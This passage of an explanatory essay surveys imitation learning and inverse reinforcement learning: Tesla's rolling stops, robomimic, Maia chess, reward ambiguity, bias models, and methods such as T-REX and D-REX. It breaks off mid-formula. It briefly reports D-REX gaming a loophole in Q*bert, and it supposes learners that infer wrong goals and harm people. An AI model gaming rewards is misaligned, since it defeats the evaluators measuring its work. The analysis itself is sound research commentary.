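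Rolling stops are the example people most often give of Tesla's cars copying human drivers, but in the best-known case Tesla's engineers programmed this human habit deliberately, and it did not come from training on human video. From October 2020, more than a year before the switch that Isaacson describes, some versions of FSD could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the software detected no other moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update.

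The most recent US investigation into traffic violations is harder to interpret. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars that entered junctions against a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. By December, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

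These two violations also appear in the NAVSIM logs, and Tesla's network may have learned them from people, but NHTSA does not blame imitation or name any other cause. Some details suggest other causes. Drivers complained that the car had failed to detect a signal correctly or had displayed the wrong colour, which would be an error of perception. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. A general habit copied from millions of drivers would be unlikely to concentrate at one junction, but a confusing layout or a map fault might cause such a cluster. Other reports describe cars that stopped fully at a red light and then drove on, which is compatible with imitation or with these other causes.

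Determining whether the system learned these violations from human drivers would require Tesla's training clips. The case for inheritance would be strong if the reviewers had let through many clips of drivers running red lights and removing those clips reduced the violations. Without that comparison, the investigation is evidence only that a system trained partly on human driving breaks traffic laws.

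### Robots and the skill of their operators

In robotics, researchers can control who gives the demonstrations. The standard comparison is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which Ajay Mandlekar, Danfei Xu and colleagues published in 2021 with a set of tasks and data called robomimic. For several simulated tasks, one proficient operator supplied 200 demonstrations. Six others supplied 50 each, and the researchers classed two of them as better, two as adequate and two as worse.

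The mixed group supplied 50% more demonstrations than the proficient operator, but clones trained on them usually did no better and often did worse. In a task where a robot arm picks up a square nut and fits it over a peg, a simple clone succeeded in 78.7% of attempts after training on the proficient operator and 52.7% after training on the mixed group. A network with a memory of recent steps succeeded in 84.0% and 78.0%, respectively.

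Both networks learned from the same flawed demonstrations, but the mixed group's data lowered the simple clone's performance by 26 percentage points and that of the network with a memory by only 6. Much of the simple clone's loss was therefore not an inevitable result of the operators' lack of skill. One likely reason for the difference is that people approach the nut in different ways. A clone that receives only the current position may switch methods halfway through, while a network that retains the last few movements can continue with the one it started.

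The comparison also changes several things at once, because the mixed group differs from the single operator in average skill, variety of methods and number of demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues did train clones separately on the better and worse operators, and the better operators generally produced better clones, which is good evidence that demonstration quality matters. It doesn't show that a clone reproduces any particular operator's mistakes, because the researchers measured how often the robots succeeded, not whether they failed in the same way as their teachers. Newer methods have since scored much higher on these tasks, so the numbers are best read as a record of how cloning worked in 2021.

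More recent work removes individual demonstrations and checks whether the robot improves, which comes closer to isolating their effect. Annie Chen, Alec Lessing and colleagues describe one such method, Demo-SCORE, in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025):

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the successful attempts from the failures.
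4. Use it to find demonstrations that resemble the failures, remove them and retrain.

Policies retrained without some of the demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all of them. Since that was the only planned change, the removed demonstrations must have been hurting performance, though they were not necessarily mistakes. For example, a person may have a reliable way of picking up a spoon by its edge that the robot cannot repeat as precisely. The method discards that technique because the robot fails with it, even though the person succeeded.

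Christopher Agia, Rohan Sinha and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *CUPID* (2025). They estimated how much each demonstration raised or lowered the trained policy's expected performance, then kept only the most useful ones. On robomimic's tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data matched the best available ones. Collecting more demonstrations does not help much if most of the new ones make the robot perform worse.

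### Chess programs that blunder like people

The clearest evidence that clones can reproduce specific human mistakes comes from chess, where a program built to do this succeeded. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen and colleagues, introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the move a person will make. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players of similar strength, with ratings ranging from around 1100 for the weakest group to around 1900 for the strongest. Maia doesn't search through possible continuations as ordinary chess engines do, so its choices come directly from what it learned about human play.

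At its best, Maia predicts slightly more than half of people's moves, well above what the researchers achieved with conventional engines set to play at reduced strength. Each network is most accurate for players close to the rating it trained on. Maia is a much cleaner test than the driving or admissions cases because its nine networks share a design and a training procedure but differ in whose games they trained on. When the network for 1100-rated players predicts a poor move and the network for 1900-rated players predicts a good one, the difference must come mainly from the players.

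Maia's predictions also show that players of the same strength tend to share many serious mistakes rather than blunder at random. According to *The Human Side of AI for Chess* (2020), a Microsoft Research article about the project, when players make a horrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time, since a typical position offers around 30 legal moves. Players may share these mistakes because the position contains a trap that looks like an opportunity.

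The remaining blunders are less predictable. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, so, like the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, it leaves out most of these scattered slips while still repeating the mistakes that many players share. As a result, the version trained on players rated 1100 plays online at a level well above 1100. Someone who uses it to practise against a typical beginner therefore faces an opponent with typical misconceptions but unusually steady play.

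Later systems follow human play more closely. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young and colleagues adapted Maia to individual players, and the adapted networks predicted a player's moves better than the general ones. So some errors that look random across many players are one player's regular habits, and a model trained on that player alone will repeat them. Maia-2, from Zhenwei Tang, Difan Jiao and colleagues (2024), replaces the nine separate networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input, so its predictions change more coherently as skill increases.

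Chess programs trained to imitate people have had difficulty matching strong players, because the record of a game contains the moves a player chose but not the calculation behind them. A program that imitates people can therefore pick up a beginner's misconceptions more easily than an expert's foresight. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025), Yiming Zhang, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues trained a program called Allie on human games, including how long people thought before each move. With imitation alone, Allie was weaker than the strongest players it was meant to match. When the researchers let it search ahead, and search longer in positions where people would think longer, its strength came within an average of 49 rating points of its opponents', who ranged from 1000 to 2600.

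## Can a learner work out what people wanted from what they did?

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover people's goals, which driving logs and game records don't include. If it succeeds, a learner can pursue what the demonstrators wanted without repeating their mistakes, but this requires distinguishing their mistakes from their preferences.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic method in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They started from a policy, assumed it was the best one, and looked for the rewards that would make it so. Under such a reward, swapping the demonstrator's action for another in any state, then carrying on as before, must not raise the return. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write this condition as

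(Pₐ − P)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state. P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ gives them when the learner always takes action a. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the discounted return from each state under the demonstrator's policy.

Many rewards besides the all-zero one can satisfy this condition, even when the learner knows most of the true reward. Suppose it knows every part of the earlier stop-sign reward except the penalty for crossing the line without stopping. Stopping returns 7.7, while driving through returns 15.2 minus 0.9 times the penalty. A driver who always stops has therefore shown only that the penalty is above 8.3. A learner that settles on 9 will also stop. But if clearing the junction becomes worth 30 points instead of 20, it will drive through, while a driver whose real penalty is 50 will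 still stop.

Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the candidates, preferring rewards under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. More varied evidence also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for demonstrators whose choices contain a particular kind of randomness, the ambiguity largely disappears if the learner sees them act on the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the stop sign example, watching the same driver both when they are in a hurry and when they are not would narrow the range of possible penalties.

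### Matching the expert's totals

A learner may not need the right reward at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can both drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". They assume only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The return of a policy is then w · μ, where w holds the unknown weights and μ holds the policy's discounted total for each feature. Their algorithm works as follows:

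1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and calculate its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 3.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the policies on the list has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Since the weights have a limited size, the difference in return, |w · μ − w · μ(expert)|, is also at most ε. This holds for every reward of the assumed form, including the true one, which the learner may never identify.

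The learner is guaranteed to do about as well as the expert, so if the expert performs badly, the learner may too. If the expert often drives too close to the kerb, a policy with the same totals does too. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later showed that a learner can sometimes do better than the expert if it knows in advance which features are good.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a simulated motorway where the car moved faster than all the other traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner reproduced all five. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of +0.234, and its policy had a slightly higher collision total than the demonstrator (0.133 against 0.117). In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any in the way. The weight on collisions was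 +0.009, so the inferred reward slightly favoured collisions even though the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so a policy can match the driver's behaviour well even when the inferred reward is wrong about the driver's motives.

### When errors look like preferences

Real demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, and often no informative reward makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic method for this kind of data, which they applied to driving routes. Many later methods share its central assumption, known as the *Boltzmann model* or noisy rationality. It holds that people can choose any action but that better ones are exponentially more likely:

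π(a | s) ∝ exp(αQ(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting well, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

For a single choice between two actions, the Boltzmann model sets the difference in value equal to the logarithm of the odds, divided by α. With α = 1, the 80 drivers who stopped and the 20 who drove through imply that stopping is worth log(80/20) ≈ 1.4 more. The model treats the minority's choice as noise, so a learner that maximises the inferred reward stops every time, whereas the clone matched the drivers' 80/20 split.

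But it does the same to any minority. In case A from earlier, where 40% of drivers stopped at the line and the rest spread their mistakes evenly over three other actions, the inferred reward for stopping is higher than for each mistake by log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.7. In case B, where half the drivers rolled through, the inferred reward for rolling through is higher than for stopping by log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.2, so the learner rolls through every time. For an isolated choice like this one, the learner behaves the same as a clone that always takes the most common action.

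Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose this smoker accepts nine out of ten cigarettes. With α = 1, the model estimates that smoking is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more to the smoker than abstaining. But suppose abstaining is really worth 1 more, and a craving adds 3.2 to the appeal of each cigarette at the moment of choice. The net appeal of smoking is still 2.2, so the behaviour is identical, but the estimate has the wrong sign, and a machine acting on it would buy the smoker more cigarettes. More data only makes the wrong estimate more precise, as the standard error falls from about 0.33 with 100 observations to 0.03 with 10,000.

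### Learning from shoplifters

Arnold and colleagues raised an objection to inverse reinforcement learning that concerns people whose behaviour, unlike the smoker's, accurately represents their goals. Their example, ShopWorld, is a shop containing one trinket, which costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to an agent with 50 dollars to spend. The agent can pick up the trinket, put it down, buy it or leave, and it loses 0.1 for each step in the shop. On leaving, it gains 60 if it has the trinket, loses 30 if it paid, and loses 100 if it is caught stealing.

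Arnold and colleagues say only that the chance of getting caught is small. If that chance is q, then, ignoring step costs, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100q. Stealing is better whenever q is below 0.3, and at q = 0.05 it is worth 55. A reinforcement learner will therefore learn to steal, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that a second learner inferring its goals from the first will also learn to steal.

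They did not run the experiment, but the conclusion follows if the inference works. The shoplifters pursue their goals without error, so a perfect account of human error would not help. The mistake was in the choice of demonstrators or of the reward they faced. Inferring the goal can even spread the harm further than cloning would, because the learner can apply the shoplifters' motive to goods and shops that no demonstrator ever saw. But if the learner has also inferred the penalty correctly, it will pay in a shop where half of all thieves get caught, because stealing there is worth only 10, while a clone would go on stealing.

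Arnold and colleagues also argue that some norms do not fit into a reward function of the usual kind. For example, when cars from two lanes take turns merging, the right action depends on who went last. If the state records only the cars' current positions, any reward based on it has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and that policy breaks the rule about half the time. Adding the last car to the state solves this case. But to cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to contain the agent's whole history, and then no state would ever recur for the learner to generalise from. Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms down in logic and letting the learner maximise reward only in ways that obey them. Wu and Lin responded by keeping a task reward and using human behaviour only to shape it.

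### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is enough to separate people's goals from their mistakes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

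Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, because watching the person in more environments need not reduce it. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

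Results of this kind usually lose their force once the learner favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For a driver who always stops at stop signs, these pairs all predict the same behaviour:

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| A safe and lawful trip | Sensibly, with some human failings |
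| Nothing (a reward of zero everywhere) | Carries out the observed policy whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the observed action in each state | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid the observed action in each state | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of a safe and lawful trip | As the first driver would plan for the opposite goal |

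The second, third and fourth pairs are degenerate, since they merely restate the policy. They are also about as simple as any pair that fits can be, because every such pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these three add only a few lines of code to the policy itself.

The last pair is more troubling. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward before planning. On this reading, the driver wants a crash but is so anti-rational that they do everything to prevent one. Two sign changes add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. A machine that chose the wrong reward would work competently towards whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

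These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of human failings needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when they hear an argument.

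Yet people guess one another's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine needs some of them too. The theorem rules out inference without any assumptions, but it leaves open how few would be enough.

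Looking inside the decision maker might supply some of the missing evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand, although Bob has been playing with great confidence. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables meant what their names suggested.

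Paul Christiano had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with these, nobody knew how to extract the person's goals. A more accurate model of the person's behaviour would predict their mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner needs a separate account of where the person goes wrong, which Christiano considered the hard part.

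### Modelling known biases

One response is to write that account by hand, one bias at a time. Reddy and colleagues did so for false beliefs about how the world responds. Evans and colleagues combined false beliefs with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people value a reward at 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth when it is d steps away. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, which they value at only 55 dollars. But they prefer 110 dollars in 31 days, valued at about 3.4 dollars, to 100 dollars in 30 days, valued at about 3.2. On day 30, they change their mind and take the 100 dollars.

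In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. No consistent preference explains her route, since she could have reached another branch of the doughnut shop sooner. A Boltzmann model therefore has to treat part of the route as noise. Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable the observed path would be for many possible Alices, with different preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels. It infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she preferred the café in advance and did not foresee the temptation.

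Another test gave the program three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The first result favors the café only slightly, but it is more cautious than a conclusion based on counting visits. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain single trips by someone who had earlier seemed to prefer the café. People rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the most plausible explanations. Their ratings suggest that the program interprets behavior the way people ordinarily do, though people can also be wrong.

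A bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner understands it. Suppose that when Alice sets out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five. With k = 1, she heads for the café only if its value divided by 6 exceeds the doughnut's divided by 4, so the café must be worth more than 1.5 times as much to her. At the shop door the café is still two steps away, and if she gives in and buys a doughnut, the café must be worth less than 3 times as much. A patient, consistent person who walked straight to the café would have revealed only that they liked it more. In *Human Irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found more generally that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a rational one if the learner has the right model of the irrationality, but that wrongly assuming noisy rationality makes inference worse.

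### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can have more of them.

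Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's moves from a map and a reward function, then worked backwards through the network to find the reward that best explained the moves on new maps. The demonstrators were simulated. Some were optimal, and others had one of five biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each type had a consistent and a noisy version.

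To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and then added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the learner was given the true reward for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, which it could use to study the demonstrator's biases. In the second, it was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started the network out imitating an optimal planner. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it.

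| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row, because without an assumption to constrain it, the network could explain the moves with almost any reward. A fairly weak assumption was enough, since starting from an optimal planner worked nearly as well as knowing thousands of true rewards.

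Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the results because the network was an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only 86% to 89%. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages across all the demonstrators give more support to learning the biases. The exact algorithm scored above 96% with two of the consistent but biased demonstrators, but it averaged only 71.9% overall, well below both learned planners, so it must have done badly with some of the others. For a learner that does not know what kind of demonstrator it is watching, the learned planner was the safer choice in these experiments, although none of them involved real people.

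### Working with a model that is slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be somewhat inaccurate, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward worsens as the model's error grows. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward. This can happen with rare actions. If a person takes an action once in 1,000 times and the learner estimates from its data that the rate is once in 10,000, the two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the inferred value of the action falls by log 10 ≈ 2.3, which is more than the gap between smoking and abstaining in the earlier example.

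Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and their experiments with simulated and human data supported this more hopeful result. Under these conditions, a more accurate model of human behaviour should lead to a more accurate inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived exact conditions for which wrong assumptions each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. In the single choices above, for example, the Boltzmann model identifies the best action as long as people choose it most often, even if its explanation of their other choices is wrong.

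### Limiting how wrong the demonstrators can be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible by at most a stated bound ε, and does not describe the mistakes behind the shortfall. For each demonstrator, the method finds every reward function consistent with the bound, then keeps only those consistent with the bounds for all demonstrators.

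Suppose a driver always drives through the stop sign and gets a return at most 5 points below the best possible. Stopping beats driving through by (0.9 × penalty) − 7.5 points, so the penalty can be at most 13.9. Stopping is the better choice when the penalty is above 8.3, so the learner allows for the driver being wrong. If a second driver always stops and gets a return at most 1 point below the best, the penalty must be between 7.2 and 13.9. A Boltzmann learner given equal numbers of recordings from the two drivers would conclude that stopping and driving through were equally good.

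Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, where zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method of the kind Ziebart and colleagues introduced, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted a reward to the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, which was mostly poor. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. A small language model trained with the new method ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

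The bounds serve as a normative assumption. A demonstrator who wanted the opposite of what they achieved would fall far short of the best possible return, so a tight enough bound rules out the reversed reward, which simplicity could not do. But someone has to supply the bounds, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them as settings when nobody knows them. A reward that scores everything equally also fits any bound, so the method needs more outside information, such as a baseline policy known to be worse than the demonstrators. A ranking of the demonstrators by quality can also help.

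The method also relies on demonstrators who fail in different ways. Each of the 20 shortcuts in the grid experiment was familiar to one of them. If they had all missed the same shortcut, no recording would have shown that it was worth taking.

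## How can a learner outperform the people whose demonstrations it uses?

A learner can beat mediocre demonstrators if it gets outside information about how good their demonstrations are. Kim and colleagues supplied a bound on how far each person fell short. Other methods use a list of desirable features, a ranking, a score for each action or a written criticism. These methods all keep demonstrations as their main data and rely on somebody's judgement, or on an assumption, about what counts as better.

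### Playing against the worst reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature totals, so a poor expert produces a poor learner. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) allow the learner to outperform the expert by having the designer specify whether more of each feature is good or bad. Once the designer flips the sign of the bad features, every weight in the true reward must be zero or positive, though the sizes of the weights remain unknown.

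Syed and Schapire treat the rest as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst beside the expert. The best margin the learner can secure is

v* = max over π, min over w, of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)],

where μ holds the discounted feature totals and the weights w add up to 1. This margin is never below zero. If the opponent had to choose first, the learner could answer with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. A theorem of John von Neumann's shows that the order of play does not change the value of such a game.

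Suppose the features are safety and progress, and an expert driver totals 0.5 on each. The learner can drive cautiously, with 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for progress, or briskly, with 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for progress. Each style loses to the expert under some weights. But a learner that picks its style by coin toss before each trip averages 0.6 on both features, so it beats the expert by 0.1 whatever the weights are.

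To find such a mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy compares well with the expert, and repeats. The final policy picks one of the intermediate policies at random for each run. Without an expert, the algorithm can still look for the policy with the best worst-case return. The designer's knowledge can therefore contribute as much as the demonstrations do.

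The method cannot correct for a feature that the designer left out or got backwards. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can enter it twice, once as each, but doing this for even one feature removes the guaranteed gain over the expert. The opponent can then put all the weight on whichever version shows no improvement, so v* falls to zero.

### Learning from a ranking

People who cannot list the right features may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), starts with demonstrations that somebody has sorted from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and R(τ) is the sum of these rewards over a demonstration τ. For each pair, the network predicts

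P(τⱼ is better than τᵢ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

Training minimises the average of −log P over the pairs in which τⱼ ranks higher. P again follows the Boltzmann model, applied to whole runs instead of single actions. An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximises the fitted reward.

The learner can improve on the best demonstration because the learned reward may continue a trend beyond the data. Suppose three drivers cross the stop line at 15, 10 and 5 km/h, and the ranker prefers the slower crossings. A network that learns to penalise speed at the line will favour a full stop, which nobody demonstrated. But the ranking also fits a reward for being slow everywhere, under which the best policy is to park, and three ranked drives are not enough to determine which trend to continue.

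On two of the three simulated robots tested, T-REX clearly outperformed its demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality. It used only the recorded states, not the demonstrators' actions.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then replaced the human ranker with noise. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

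1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones, at several different rates.
3. Rank the runs by how little noise they contain.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a reinforcement learner on it.

D-REX needs no labels, but it assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. The researchers tested it on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. These are some of the scores from 2019:

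| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. However, the demonstrators were partly trained programs, and each D-REX score is the best of three training runs. Its huge score on Q*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so it outscored its demonstrators there without playing better in any ordinary sense.

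Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrators. Let δ be the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and let g be the largest gap between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the truly best one. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights of limited size, the learner wins if

best possible return − demonstrators' average return > g + 2δ/(1 − γ).

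With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 2, so the demonstrators must fall short of the best return by more than 2 points plus whatever g adds. With γ = 0.99, the term rises to 20. Good demonstrators are therefore hard to beat with certainty, because a small error in the reward can reduce the learner's return by more than there is to gain. Checking the condition would also require the true reward, which the learner doesn't have.

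Rankings help reduce δ. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random, correct comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that remain possible, so ten comparisons would eliminate 99.9% of them. But an incorrect comparison can eliminate the true reward.

*Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) derives a similar condition without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It models a demonstrator's mistakes as errors in judging the reward, which are drawn anew for each choice and average zero. The proof therefore covers random errors but not errors that all demonstrators make in the same direction.

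### Giving better demonstrations more weight

Another group of methods continues to clone but lets some recorded actions count for more. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* shows that many of them minimise the same quantity,

−Σ R(s, a) log π(a | s),

where R(s, a) is a quality score between 0 and 1. Ordinary cloning sets every score to 1, and filtering sets some of them to 0. With unlimited data, the resulting policy is proportional to f(a | s) × R(s, a), the share of demonstrators who took the action multiplied by its score.

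In case B, 40% of drivers stopped at the line, 50% rolled through and 10% stopped past it. If stopping at the line scores 1 and the other two actions score 0.2, the weighted clone stops at the line 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 77% of the time. If no driver had stopped at the line, the clone would never do so, whatever the scores, because each score is multiplied by how often drivers took that action.

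The scores can come from people, as when Tesla's staff graded clips, or from a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell a trusted set of expert demonstrations from the rest. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* proposes a method that needs neither. The method also considers actions within a chosen distance of the recorded one, because the person may have meant one of those, and favours whichever make the policy most consistent. This can correct scattered slips but not a habit that everybody shares, because such a habit is already consistent.

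If the log includes rewards, the score can depend on an action's *advantage*, which is its expected return minus the average return from that state. The rewards can also be used to train a *return-conditioned* policy. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer (2021) from Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, trains on good and bad runs alike, with the return still to come as an extra input. After training, the engineer sets that input to a high return, and the policy predicts what the demonstrators did when they got one.

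A return-conditioned policy can learn to imitate actions that earned a high return only by luck. Suppose stopping at the sign always returns 8, while driving through returns 14 95% of the time and causes a crash, with a return of −1,000, the other 5%. Driving through averages about −37, so its advantage is strongly negative. But every run that returned 14 drove through the sign, so a policy conditioned on a return of 14 will drive through it too.

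Scoring each action by its advantage also lets a learner combine the best parts of different runs. If one driver handles the first junction well and the second badly, and another does the reverse, the learner can learn from the good half of each drive. Filtering by the return of the whole drive would rate both drives as equally mediocre.

Aviral Kumar, Joey Hong and colleagues compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged actions and rewards without any new attempts, in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022). They found that offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning even when all the data comes from experts, particularly if only a few states are critical and many actions would work in the others. Cloning trains a learner to reproduce every choice, while rewards help it identify which choices matter. On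 long tasks, offline learners trained on poor but sufficiently varied data could even beat clones trained on expert data. The advantage depends on rewards that measure the right thing, and the learner still has little evidence about actions that nobody tried.

### Estimating how each person goes wrong

Quality scores usually treat a demonstrator as more or less good. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, separate two ways of being bad. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i pursues the shared reward r plus a personal deviation εᵢ, and chooses actions with probability proportional to

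exp(βᵢ Q(s, a)),

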